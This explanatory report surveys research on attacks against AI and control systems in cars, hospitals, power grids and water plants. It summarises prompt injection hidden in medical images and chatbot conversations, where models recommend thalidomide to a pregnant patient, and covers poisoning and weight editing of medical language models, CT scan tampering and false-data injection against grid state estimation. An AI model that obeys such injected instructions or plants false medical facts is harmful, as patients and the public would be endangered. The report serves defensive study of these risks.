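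Training models for driving may not protect them from attacks. *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested two models built for driving and four general ones. Its attack reduced their scores by an average of 19.6%. This was a different kind of attack from a printed sign, so the result doesn't show how often a driving model would obey one.

A car can't ignore all text, because it should obey a road worker holding up a stop sign. But it shouldn't obey a prankster whose sign says to drive on. Telling the two apart is as hard as distinguishing legitimate instructions from malicious ones in a referral letter. A simpler safeguard is to let signs make the car more cautious but never let them override the detection of a pedestrian. That would prevent the attack at the crossing, though an attacker could still use a sign to make the car stop.

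### Production vehicles in 2026

Researchers published several new attacks in 2026, but they don't appear to have tested any of them on a production driver-assistance system or a robotaxi. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes a vehicle that drives ahead of its target and displays a series of patterns that lead the target to a destination the attacker chooses. The researchers tested this in a simulator and on a small model car. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes a fixed pattern on a car that makes the car appear to cut in front of the vehicle behind, causing that vehicle to brake.

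*Off the Rails* (2026) tested printed patches against newer systems that use a single model to plan a path directly from sensor data. For one system, the share of cases with a dangerously short time to collision rose from 4.9% to 22.8%. The tests used recorded driving data, so other road users could not react to the attacked car. The University of Florida's work comes closer to road conditions because it used a real vehicle, but it took place at a test site.

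This gap exists partly because commercial driving software is secret, cars are expensive, and testing an attack in traffic would be reckless. Robotaxis are even harder to test because outsiders can't buy them. Researchers often warn companies about attacks they have tried only on public models. For example, *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) reports that its team informed Mercedes, Mobileye and Tesla of an infrared attack without having tested any manufacturer's own system. The companies may have run their own tests, but outsiders can't judge unpublished results.

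There also appears to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone maliciously using an adversarial example or a false sensor signal against a vehicle on a public road. The closest parallel is probably the San Francisco protest with traffic cones, which needed no knowledge of machine learning.

As with misread scans, the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried. Khan and colleagues cite 617 autonomous-vehicle crashes reported to the US road safety regulator between July 2021 and May 2024. An attack would be hard to spot among crashes like these once the attacker had removed the sticker or switched off the laser. A car that brakes for a phantom obstacle and then drives on may not prompt an investigation.

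## Can clinical AI be manipulated, and would clinicians notice?

Medical images are in some ways easier to attack than the road signs that self-driving cars read, as Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*. A sticker on a road sign has to fool the model at many distances and in changing light. A scan usually reaches the model as a file, and hospitals take most scans in standard positions and at standard exposures. The researchers also noted that nearly all the most successful medical image models shared a handful of designs, so an attacker could build a similar model and expect an attack that fooled it to transfer to the target.

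### Changes too faint to see

The team built three models of the kinds then attracting most attention, to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, a collapsed lung in chest X-rays and melanoma in pictures of moles. To attack the models, they either changed the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice or pasted in a conspicuous patch that works on any image. For the black-box versions, they developed the attack on a separately trained model of the same design.

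| Share of images classified correctly | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Faint change, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Faint change, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch made from an ordinary image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

The last row is a control. Its patch came from a real image that the model confidently assigned to the wrong answer. It did far less damage than the calculated patches, so covering part of the picture was not enough to produce the same effect. However, these models had no defences, and even the black-box attacker knew which model design to copy.

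### Fraud as a motive

A year later, in *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning*, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) found some of the clearest motives for such attacks in medical billing. Many American doctors earn a fee for each procedure, and insurers increasingly use machine learning to look for suspicious claims. Suppose an insurer pays for the removal of a mole only if its own model classifies the mole as malignant. A dishonest dermatologist might first send in a picture of someone else's melanoma. The insurer could respond by checking that the picture belongs to the patient, since skin photographs, retinal images and X-rays are often as individual as fingerprints. The dermatologist would have a reason to add faint noise to a picture of the patient's own mole only if the insurer made this check.

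Others also have motives to manipulate clinical AI. An insurer could hide mild eye disease to avoid paying for surgery, and a drug company could make a trial's results look better. A doctor who is certain that a patient needs a strong painkiller might choose phrases that lower the patient's score on an opioid-risk model.

Finlayson and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had yet found a sophisticated attack of this kind in healthcare, but they did find doctors choosing billing codes with the insurer's software in mind. The Endocrine Society's website, for example, advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers would probably refuse that combination. It suggested billing instead for the conditions that make up the syndrome, such as hypertension. Every code in such a claim can be true. This fits the view that attackers use the easiest method available,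 and it suggests that insurers won't see much calculated noise until they have blocked simpler tricks.

As a first defence, the team proposed that hospitals store a hash of each image when it is captured, so that investigators can tell whether anyone changed it later. The 2018 paper raises the possibility that an eye doctor could stick a patch on the camera lens. The hash would not detect this, because the patch would be part of the original image.

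### Tumours that radiologists believed

These attacks fool the model, but a person looking at the image may still reach the right diagnosis. Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, altered lung scans to mislead people too. Their software takes a small cube out of a three-dimensional scan, blanks out the middle and uses a generative model to fill the gap with tissue that matches the surroundings. One version was trained on tumours and adds them, while the other was trained on tissue with only tiny, harmless nodules and removes tumours by replacing them with similar tissue.

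Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, read 80 scans without knowing that the researchers had altered 60 of them. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients whose scans had tumours added. They judged 94% of the patients whose scans had tumours removed to be healthy, though the figure is 90% when calculated from the paper's patient-by-patient results. They made only one mistake in 60 readings of unaltered scans.

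The researchers then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. The radiologists still accepted 60% of the added tumours as real and missed 87% of the removals. These figures are rough, because the second test contained only five scans of each kind, but removals are plausibly harder to detect. A radiologist can examine an added tumour for signs of forgery, and one of the three learned to recognise a telltale pattern, whereas a removed tumour leaves much less to examine. The warning also led the radiologists to suspect unaltered scans.

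Adversarial training would not help much against an added tumour. The altered scan shows what looks like a real tumour, so a model that reads images as a radiologist does should report cancer. In the first test, a screening model that had won a $1 million competition reported cancer for all 30 patients with added tumours.

The hospital therefore has to protect the scan on its way from the scanner to the radiologist. In a covert penetration test, Mirsky and colleagues intercepted and altered scans in the network of a working hospital. They found that hospitals did not commonly encrypt this internal traffic, partly because older scanners and databases could not handle encryption. If the scanner digitally signs each image and the radiologist's screen checks the signature, an intruder cannot change a scan along the way unnoticed.

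Editing the patient's medical record would still be easier, as Raff and colleagues argue, but a doctor who doubts an entry in the record can check it against the scan. If the intruder has changed the scan instead, the doctor's usual source of confirmation is wrong.

### Instructions hidden in scans

Written instructions can mislead models that read medical images, much as printed signs misled driving models. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested four general-purpose models on 18 images, each showing a confirmed cancer. The images included CT, MRI and ultrasound scans, microscope slides and photographs of skin. The researchers hid an instruction to describe the organ as healthy in the image itself, the image before it or the accompanying text.

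| Model | Cancers missed without the instruction | Cancers missed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The models were poor at the task even without an attack. They often failed to identify the organ in the picture, and each missed at least 17% of obvious cancers, which makes them of little use for diagnosis. All four date from 2024, so the percentages may not describe current models.

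The tests of defences may have more lasting value. The researchers tried an appeal to ethical behaviour, a second copy of the model to check the first copy's answer, and both together. None of these worked for three of the models. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical appeal reduced successful attacks from 64.8% to 27.8%. A second copy may well fail because it shares the first's weaknesses.

Hospitals may not control where such an instruction enters, because patients often bring scans on disc from an outside imaging centre and the instruction could already be in the file. A hospital can avoid this attack by using a conventional image classifier for diagnosis, which only assigns labels and cannot follow written instructions. Faint changes to the pixels may still cause it to misclassify a scan.

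### False text in the training data

A language model can also learn false medical information before any hospital uses it. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of a model's training text with misinformation about vaccines. This was one million of 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), in 2,000 articles that cost $5 to generate, according to details quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. Harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%.

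The attacker doesn't need access to the developer's computers. Developers collect much of their training text from the web, so publishing the articles online may be enough. Alber and colleagues found that most medical terms in The Pile, a widely used training collection, came from PubMed, a US government library of medical research. But a significant share came from ordinary web pages that no expert had checked.

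The experiment used models with 1.3 billion or 4 billion weights, which is small by commercial standards. The researchers put the false articles directly into the training data, skipping any filtering that a developer might do. They tested how the models continued short openings about a medical topic, not how they answered patients. The result shows that a tiny amount of false text can have an effect, but not how large the effect would be in a commercial chatbot.

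The most popular open benchmarks could not detect the poisoned models, according to NYU Langone, where the team works. Most medical benchmarks consist of multiple-choice exam questions spread over many subjects. MedQA, for example, has 1,273 questions in its English test set, so if the poisoning changed the answers to two questions about vaccines, the score would move by less than 0.2 percentage points, which nobody would notice. A model may also pick the right answer from a list and still write something harmful when it has to compose its own. The team found the harm by having people read hundreds of passages that the models had written.

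### Checking the output against known facts

Alber and colleagues also built a check that doesn't rely on the poisoned model. It uses a knowledge graph, a database of facts in the form "this drug treats that disease". Theirs contained 21,706 medical concepts and 416,302 relationships between them, which an algorithm had extracted from published research. The check has three steps:

1. A separate language model, GPT-4, breaks the text into simple statements of the same form.
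2. Another program matches the terms in each statement to the closest concepts in the graph, so that two names for one disease count as the same.
3. If the graph contains no such relationship, the check flags the text as possibly harmful.

It caught 91.9% of the harmful passages. To see how many false alarms it raised, one can use its F1 score, a combined measure of accuracy that *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* gives as 85.7%. If r is the share of harmful passages caught and p is the share of flagged passages that really are harmful, then:

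F1 = 2pr/(p + r)

With r = 0.919 and F1 = 0.857, p is about 0.80, so about one flagged passage in five was harmless.

The false alarms would probably be a bigger problem in ordinary use, where harmful answers are rarer. If half the passages in the test were harmful, for example, the check must have flagged about 23% of the harmless ones. At that rate, in a service where only one answer in 1,000 is harmful, it would flag about 226 answers in every 1,000 to catch that one, and doctors would soon stop reading the warnings.

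The graph may also lack new treatments, and it records few negative facts, so the researchers had to add a separate step for statements such as "aspirin does not treat haemorrhagic stroke". The check might still work well for a narrow task, such as comparing a recommended drug with a list of approved uses, because the list can be nearly complete and a false alarm only sends the case to a pharmacist.

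An attacker with access to the finished model can edit its weights directly. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024), Han, Nebelung and colleagues planted false medical facts in a model by changing 1.1% of its weights, and the model performed as well as before on other medical tasks. A digital signature on the model file would reveal this change, but not poisoning that happened before the developer signed the file.

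### Hidden instructions in a medical conversation

Prompt injection requires no influence over training. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated conversations between a patient and a chatbot. They wrote 12 scenarios, such as a pregnant woman with nausea or a person with a tension headache, and chose an unsafe recommendation for each. They then ran every scenario on three models, three times with a hidden instruction and three times without:

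12 scenarios × 3 models × 3 runs × 2 conditions = 216 conversations

Each conversation had six turns, and the instruction appeared in the third. In some scenarios, the instruction used the patient's details to make the bad advice sound natural. In the more dangerous ones, it supported the advice with invented studies or guidelines.

With the instruction, the models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 conversations (94.4%), compared with 4 of 108 control conversations. In 75 of the 108 conversations with the instruction, the recommendation was still there by the sixth turn, after the patient had asked about safety.

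The 94.4% figure combines very different harms. Of the 102 successes, 45 involved red ginseng, a herbal remedy, and others involved opioids or drugs that are dangerous in pregnancy. The most serious scenario involved thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite recommended it to the pregnant patient in all six attempts, while Claude 3 Haiku refused in all three.

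These were small, cheap models. In October 2025, the researchers tried a refined attack on three flagship models, running only the thalidomide scenario, five times per model. The attack succeeded in all five runs against both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in four of five against Claude Sonnet 4.5. None of the models recommended thalidomide without the attack. Five runs are too few to give a precise rate, since an attack that works 70% of the time would succeed five times in a row about 17% of the time. But 14 successes in 15 attempts show that the flagship models of late 2025 were not reliably safe. Lee and colleagues caution that later updates may change how vulnerable the models are.

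The threat model matters more than the exact percentage. For the flagship test, the researchers assumed malicious code was already running in the patient's browser, perhaps in an extension, and changed the patient's message before the chatbot received it. An attacker with that much control could usually change the chatbot's reply on the screen too, without needing to fool the model. The study is therefore better evidence of how readily models accept false instructions than of how often patients would encounter such attacks.

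The same weakness would be more worrying if the attacker only had to supply a document, such as a referral letter or a web page that the chatbot looks up. Lee and colleagues mention such routes but did not test them. They also included no clinicians in the conversations. A patient can act alone on bad advice about ginseng, but thalidomide requires a prescription, so a doctor and a pharmacist would normally have a chance to object.

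### What a doctor can catch

Many researchers rely on clinicians as the final safeguard. Clusmann and colleagues, for instance, suggest that human experts double-check highly critical decisions. But experts might not notice a problem. In an October 2026 preprint, *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues), 225 physicians made harmful decisions at 49% of targeted points with a hostile AI assistant, compared with 2% with an aligned one.

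Expertise is most useful when the doctor has information that the attacker could not change. The three radiologists who read the altered lung scans had only those scans. An earlier scan from another hospital might have shown that a tumour had appeared or vanished suspiciously fast, though tumours do sometimes grow quickly and treatment can shrink them. A biopsy would reveal most added tumours as fake, but it is invasive and the patient would not otherwise have needed it. The radiologists judged that about a third of the added tumours called for an immediate biopsy or surgery. A removed tumour is less likely to be caught this way, because a clean scan gives nobody a reason to order another test.

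Doctors also need time to notice errors. The radiologists in that experiment spent about ten minutes on each scan, while a doctor who mainly approves an AI system's recommendations may spend far less. Hospitals could occasionally insert cases with known errors to check whether reviewers still catch them, as airports test screeners with fake weapons in luggage scanners.

### Utah's prescriptions without a reviewing doctor

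Utah's prescription pilot may soon test what happens without this safeguard. In July 2026, doctors were still reviewing every renewal that Doctronic's AI proposed, but the company expected to fully automate renewals soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The head of the state's medical licensing board said he and his colleagues had learned of the pilot from the news. Eleven board members asked the state to halt it, but the state refused, according to Constantin's *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (2026). A panel of five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversees the pilot.

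At the rates reported after the pilot's first five months, 1,000 requests would lead to 720 proposed renewals, and the reviewing physicians would disagree with about 65 of them. Without a reviewer, those 65 would go ahead. Not all would be dangerous, since a physician may just prefer a blood test first, and the published figures don't show how many could have caused harm.

One way a patient can try to deceive the system is to type text that makes the model ignore its rules. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, an October 2026 review, calls this direct prompt injection. A reviewing doctor has a fair chance of catching it, because the result is likely to look odd, such as a renewal for a drug the patient never took. Ordinary software can catch it too. ABC News describes a check against a national pharmacy database to confirm that the patient has a valid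 prescription. If separate software enforces that check and the list of permitted drugs, nothing the patient types can change either.

The second is to lie, for example by denying a side effect or a pregnancy. The database can't correct this, and a doctor who reads the same typed answers probably can't either. Removing the doctor therefore reduces protection against lies less than one might expect, unless the doctor would have called the patient or asked for a test.

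Automation would also make it easier to repeat a successful trick. A doctor who sees three oddly similar requests in one morning may become suspicious, but the AI may handle each as if it were the first. Before doctors stop checking every order, Utah could have its outside red team repeat its attacks with no doctor involved and count the unsafe renewals that would reach a pharmacy.

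## Can false data mislead the software that runs power and water systems?

Grid operators can usually check a meter's reading against others, because hundreds or thousands of meters measure the same network and the laws of physics determine how their readings should relate. If one meter shows 100 MW entering a junction and the others show only 60 MW leaving it, at least one of them is wrong. Control rooms have long used this redundancy to catch faulty meters, but it works less well against someone who can falsify several readings at once.

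### How an operator estimates the state of a grid

Meters are slightly inaccurate and don't cover everything, so control-room software looks for the condition of the network that best fits all the readings. Engineers call this state estimation. The state consists of the voltage at every bus, a junction where lines, generators and customers connect. Once the software has estimated the voltages, it can calculate the power flowing on every line. In a simplified version, known as the DC model, the readings depend on the state as follows:

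z = Hx + e

Here z lists the m readings, x the n unknown quantities, and e the meters' errors. H is a table of numbers that depends on the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. There are normally many more readings than unknowns. In a standard research model with 300 buses, H has 1,122 rows (one per reading) and 300 columns (one per unknown).

The software picks the estimate x̂ with the smallest squared differences between the actual readings and the readings it predicts. If W holds a weight for each meter, with higher weights for more accurate ones, the estimate is:

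x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

The mismatch that remains is the residual:

r = ‖z − Hx̂‖

If r exceeds a threshold, the software reports bad data. A common next step is to discard the reading that fits worst and repeat the calculation. Operators set the threshold according to how often they will accept a false alarm.

### False readings that agree with one another

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, found a way past this test. Suppose an attacker chooses any list of errors c and adds Hc to the readings. The new estimate is:

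(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

The second part reduces to c because (HᵀWH)⁻¹ cancels HᵀWH. The mismatch between the readings and the new estimate is then:

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The attacker has shifted the estimate by c without changing the residual. A stricter threshold would not help, because the false readings are the same ones untampered meters would give if the true state had shifted by c.

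A grid with one unknown and three equally accurate meters shows the difference between a clumsy attack and a coordinated one. If H = (1, 2, 1), the second meter reads twice as much as the others, and the estimate of the unknown is (z₁ + 2z₂ + z₃)/6.

| Added to the three readings | Readings | Estimate | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10, 20, 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 3, 0, 0 | 13, 20, 10 | 10.5 | 2.7 |
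| 3, 6, 3 | 13, 26, 13 | 13 | 0 |
| 3, 6, 0 | 13, 26, 10 | 12.5 | 2.7 |

An attacker who changes only the first meter's reading barely moves the estimate and leaves a mismatch that the software can catch. Changing all three readings in proportion moves the estimate to 13 and leaves no mismatch. The changes can be large because the false readings only have to be consistent with one another, whereas an adversarial image has to stay close to the original.

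Real control rooms generally use a more accurate, nonlinear model, so the attack might not have worked on them. Teixeira, Dán and colleagues (2010), in *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System*, tested it on real control-room software connected to a virtual network of 14 substations. When they falsified only the reading for a line that normally carries 260 MW, the software detected changes above about 30 MW. When they used the simple linear model to alter seven readings at five substations, they shifted the line's reading by 150 MW without triggering a bad-data alarm. At 200 MW, the software could no longer find a solution.

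An alert operator might still have noticed something wrong. To shift the target reading by 100 MW, the researchers had to raise another one from 40 to 314 MW. At a shift of 150 MW, warnings about what would happen if equipment failed rose from 2 to 27. Those warnings could also have led an operator to take corrective action the grid didn't need.

Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, show that the weakness extends beyond the linear model. If false readings satisfy the nonlinear equations closely enough, a residual test can't reliably tell them from normal data, however the attacker found them. This limit also applies to neural-network detectors that check whether readings fit a learned pattern. In simulations of grids with 14 to 200 buses, Xiao and Weng produced such readings from past data and the general form of the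 equations, without a detailed model of the specific grid. They used real consumption records to vary the demand, but the meter readings were simulated.

### What the attacker needs

The attacker has to falsify the right meters. In a longer version of the original paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) found that four meters were enough to create some undetectable error in every test grid they tried, from 9 buses to 300. Most buses connect to only a few others, so a false value at one affects few readings. But an attacker with four meters has to accept whatever error those meters allow. Putting a chosen error into a particular variable of the 300-bus grid took up to 27 meters. An attacker who controlled a random 30% of the meters had about a 60% chance of finding a combination that worked.

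An attacker may need fewer break-ins than there are meters, because one device usually collects all the readings at a substation. Even so, Teixeira's attack would have required access to five of these devices.

The attacker also needs some knowledge of the network. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the network's layout changes often, as equipment fails or is taken offline for maintenance, and that normally only the control centre has the current version. According to *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026), an attacker who knew the operator's estimate could evade the nonlinear test, but this estimate is hard to obtain in practice. Researchers have also found conditions under which an imperfect attack goes undetected.

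In *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN*, Takiddin (2026) considers a more limited attacker, who has no internal model of the grid and can alter readings from only some of the sensors. Earlier studies that ignored the limit on sensors may have overstated what an attacker can do, since false readings must also agree with the unaltered ones. Takiddin also argues that researchers should not judge an attack only by how often it evades detection, because an undetected attack may still have little effect on the estimate of the grid's state.

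### Whether a false estimate causes damage

Chu, Zhang and colleagues make the strongest case against the feasibility of these attacks in *N − 1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks*. "N − 1" is the rule that a grid must stay within its limits if any single line or generator fails. Operators who follow it leave spare capacity on their lines, which an attacker has to use up before anything overloads.

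Chu and colleagues simulated an artificial Texas grid with 2,000 buses. They first tried an attack designed with an earlier method, which assumes that the operator uses simplified software to set the output of each power station. The attacker's calculation predicted that a transformer at 77% of its limit would overload. When the operator used more realistic software, the flow through the transformer didn't change.

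Chu and colleagues then gave the attacker complete knowledge of the operator's software. The attack still caused no overload while all the equipment was working, even when the attacker could make local demand appear up to 90% higher or lower than it was. Overloads appeared only if another line also failed, and then on just 8 of the 25 lines and transformers targeted. Most were less than 10% above the limit, which leaves time to respond. One attack required control of measurements across more than 800 buses. The researchers point out that an attacker who could make a line fail at the right moment could trip several lines and wouldn't need false data.

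*A Verifiable Framework for Cyber-Physical Attacks and Countermeasures* (2021), which used a realistic simulation of control-room software, also found that published attacks do not easily cause such problems. It comes from the same university, so it is not fully independent support. Both results concern grids with spare capacity, and a grid that has just lost several lines in a storm may have much less. False data could also make electricity more expensive without overloading anything.

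False readings may be more useful for hiding another attack. *Comprehensively Analyzing the Impact of Cyberattacks on Power Grids* (2023) simulates intruders who send commands that cut off the power from two renewable plants, then delay the response by sending the control room readings that match the grid's earlier condition. Detecting false readings doesn't completely solve the problem, because if the software discards the suspect readings, the operator may be unable to see what is happening in that part of the grid.

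No calculated attack like Liu's appears to have been publicly confirmed on an operating grid. Intruders who have cut power did so by sending commands to breakers. However, the Stuxnet malware did use false readings to hide damage at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, replaying normal readings to operators while it interfered with the centrifuges.

The blackout of August 2003, which affected an area of North America with about 50 million people, shows that the failure of a state estimator can do harm even without an attacker. That afternoon, a regional coordinator's estimator failed to produce a usable result because its model did not include the outage of one line. An analyst corrected the error but forgot to restart the automatic calculation. The estimator's failure was only one of several causes of the blackout, but it kept the coordinator from recognising the growing danger in time.

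### Protected meters and independent measurements

Operators don't have to secure every meter. If the operator in the three-meter example protects the third meter, perhaps by authenticating its messages, an attacker can change only the other two. The table's last row shows this case, where the residual of 2.7 reveals the attack.

In a larger grid, the protected meters' readings need to be enough to determine the whole state. Hc is then zero at all of these meters only if c is zero, so every undetectable attack would have to change a protected reading. This takes at least as many protected meters as there are unknowns, or about 300 of the 1,122 in the 300-bus grid. An operator who can't afford to protect that many can start with the meters whose protection forces the attacker to falsify the most other readings.

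Teixeira and colleagues calculated how many readings an attacker would have to change to falsify each one in their network. The number was three or four for about a third of the readings. For some others, it was more than 20, or no attack was possible. Adding every possible meter made the attacks harder, but all the vulnerable readings could still be falsified.

The software also needs a list of which meters are protected. In the table's last row, the three readings differ from their predicted values by 0.5, 1 and 2.5, and the largest gap is at the protected meter, whose reading is true. Software that discards the worst-fitting reading would discard this one and keep the two false ones. Giving the protected meter much more weight would prevent this.

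New meters help most if the attacker can't reach them in the same way as the old ones. A phasor measurement unit, for example, uses satellite time signals to measure the timing of the voltage directly, but it adds little protection if its data pass through the same compromised substation device. Chu and colleagues also suggest encrypting readings near vulnerable lines, reducing the permitted load on those lines, and looking for unusual changes in local demand. This last check could catch readings that are physically consistent but imply that a town's consumption has suddenly moved elsewhere.

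### False weather and demand forecasts

A utility can't protect every data source in this way, because some data come from outside companies. Operators use demand forecasts to decide which power stations to start the next day, and those forecasts depend heavily on the weather.

Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, trained three kinds of neural network to forecast electricity demand, using Swiss demand and weather data from 2015 to 2017. The attacker did not know the networks' parameters but could change each temperature by up to 4°F (about 2°C), working out the changes either on a substitute model or by querying the real one. The average forecast error rose from about 1.6% to between 9% and 13%.

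An error of that size can exceed the operator's reserve. If demand will be 9,000 MW and the forecast is 10% too low, the operator plans for 8,100 MW. A 3% reserve adds only 243 MW, so the remaining 657 MW has to come from spare capacity in the generators already running. When Chen and colleagues simulated ten weeks of operation, the supply fell short on 27% to 31% of days and some customers would have lost power.

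The forecast errors are better evidence than the power cuts, because Chen and colleagues used real demand data for the forecasts but a simulated power system with only seven generators. The simulated operator could not start another generator during the day when demand rose above the forecast, or import power from a neighbouring country. The attacker also had the advantage of a substitute model trained on exactly the same data as the real one. A utility could make the attack harder by comparing temperatures from several weather services before using them.

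Later studies cover other uses of forecasts. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) examines how false weather data could disrupt the plan for reconnecting customers after a blackout. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026) tests attacks on electricity price forecasts for November 2025. Most of the changes were to the solar and wind forecasts that the model used as inputs. The stronger attacks changed the data enough for a person to spot them fairly easily, and some produced impossible values, such as negative solar output, that simple software can remove.

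An attacker might instead target the AI that produces the weather forecast. *FABLE* (2025) reports a similar trade-off with existing methods of attack. Larger changes can bring the forecast for one place closer to what the attacker wants, but they are easier to see and also make the forecast wrong elsewhere.

Developers have tried to make forecasting models more resistant to false data. *Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting* (2023) uses adversarial training. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ₀ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) addresses poisoned demand records with a method meant to limit the influence of records that don't fit the rest.

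### Anomaly detectors in water plants

Much of the research on learned anomaly detectors for water companies relies on SWaT, a small working treatment plant in Singapore. *Anomaly Detection with Generative Adversarial Networks for Multivariate Time Series* (2018) describes the plant's six stages, from raw water storage to purified water, and the 36 attacks researchers carried out while recording data in 2016.

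These testbeds provide physical evidence that false readings can disrupt a water system. *MAD-GAN* (2019) describes an attack on WADI, a related testbed for water distribution. Researchers falsified a sensor's readings so that a tank seemed nearly empty. The PLC turned on the intake pump and cut off the supply to the next stage, whose tanks then began to empty. The PLC was following its normal program, so the attack did not have to fool any AI. A learned detector would have helped if it had flagged the readings as implausible.

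An attacker may also try to deceive the detector. *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) tests a detector that predicts the next readings, adds up its prediction errors and raises an alarm when the total grows too large. Small calculated changes to the data significantly reduced its accuracy on both SWaT and WADI. The attacker also had to keep the readings consistent with the states of the pumps and valves, because many plants have separate software that checks whether they match. In SWaT, these checks cover 11 sensors and 20 pumps, valves and similar devices.

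Some of these rules follow directly from physics. If q₁ is the flow into a tank, q₂ the flow out, A the area of its base and t the time that has passed, the water level should change by:

(q₁ − q₂)t/A

If a water tank with a base of 10 square metres takes in 5 cubic metres an hour and releases 3, its level should rise by 20 centimetres in an hour. A false report of a falling level would contradict the flow readings, but an attacker who also falsifies the flow meters can make all the readings agree. A coordinated attack on a power grid similarly leaves the residual, the difference between measured and estimated values, unchanged. A float switch wired directly to the pump would still stop the tank from overflowing.

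Attackers can also corrupt the data a detector learns from. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) compares eleven detectors after contaminating their SWaT training data. Detectors that did well with clean data were not necessarily robust, so a utility can't safely choose one by its ordinary test score. *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025) uses altered recordings of the SWaT attacks to train more robust detectors. Both studies rely on recordings from one small plant, and a city's water system has different equipment, more varied demand and many more ordinary faults.

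### Learned grid controllers

A learned controller chooses actions rather than only producing a forecast or an alarm, so false readings could lead it to issue a harmful command without a person making a mistake. Researchers usually train such a controller by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and receives a higher score for good results, such as keeping voltages within limits.

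*Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) trains such a controller on both normal and altered readings. The researchers tested it on a simulated network with 123 buses and 20 solar installations, using three basic demand patterns that it had not seen in training. This is a reasonable first experiment, but a real network would expose the controller to many more conditions.

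*Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of programs that learn to reroute power by changing connections in the grid, reports a significant gap between the test cases and real grids. In its own experiments on a 14-bus network, the programs struggled when the simulator included an adversary. The adversary in this line of research typically disconnects power lines, so the result is better evidence of how such programs handle damage than of how they handle false data.

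A utility can constrain a learned controller with hard limits and back it up with a conventional controller, as in the Simplex design. But if the limits and the learned controller rely on the same falsified state estimate, both will fail. Protective relays avoid this problem on individual lines. A relay measures the current at its own location and opens the breaker if the current is too high, without using the control room's estimate.

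## How hospitals, vehicles and utilities have been broken into, and what AI has changed

In the best-documented attacks on cars, power grids, water systems and hospitals, the attackers got into a computer or controller and then misused it or shut it down, rather than fooling an AI model. AI has played a part in such break-ins only recently, and so far mainly as a tool for the attacker.

### Break-ins before AI tools

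In 2015 two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, took control of a Jeep Cherokee from miles away while a *Wired* journalist, who had agreed to the experiment, drove it along a motorway near St. Louis. They reached the car's internal network through the mobile connection of its entertainment system. They disabled the accelerator in traffic. Later, in a car park, they disabled the brakes and the Jeep rolled into a ditch. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles to fix the software, and the mobile operator Sprint blocked the route on its network.

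Miller and Valasek could turn the steering wheel only when the Jeep was in reverse, apparently because the car accepted electronic steering commands only for parking. A driverless car has to accept these commands at any speed, so an intruder with the same access could do more.

On 23 December 2015, intruders cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies. Months earlier, they had used malicious email attachments to get into the office networks, where they stole staff logins and eventually reached the control systems. They used the companies' own remote-control software to open breakers at dozens of substations. They also erased control-room computers and jammed a call centre with fake calls. Staff restored power within about six hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand, but the companies ran parts of their networks manually for much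 longer.

In November 2023, an intruder took over a programmable logic controller (PLC) at a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, that maintained water pressure for two nearby townships. The controller was reachable from the internet and apparently still had its default password. Its screen showed an anti-Israel message, an alarm went off, and workers switched the station to manual operation, so customers kept their water. US agencies blamed CyberAv3ngers, a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, which had attacked the same make of controller elsewhere. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has since told utilities that attacks by Iranian-affiliated groups forced several water systems onto manual operation.

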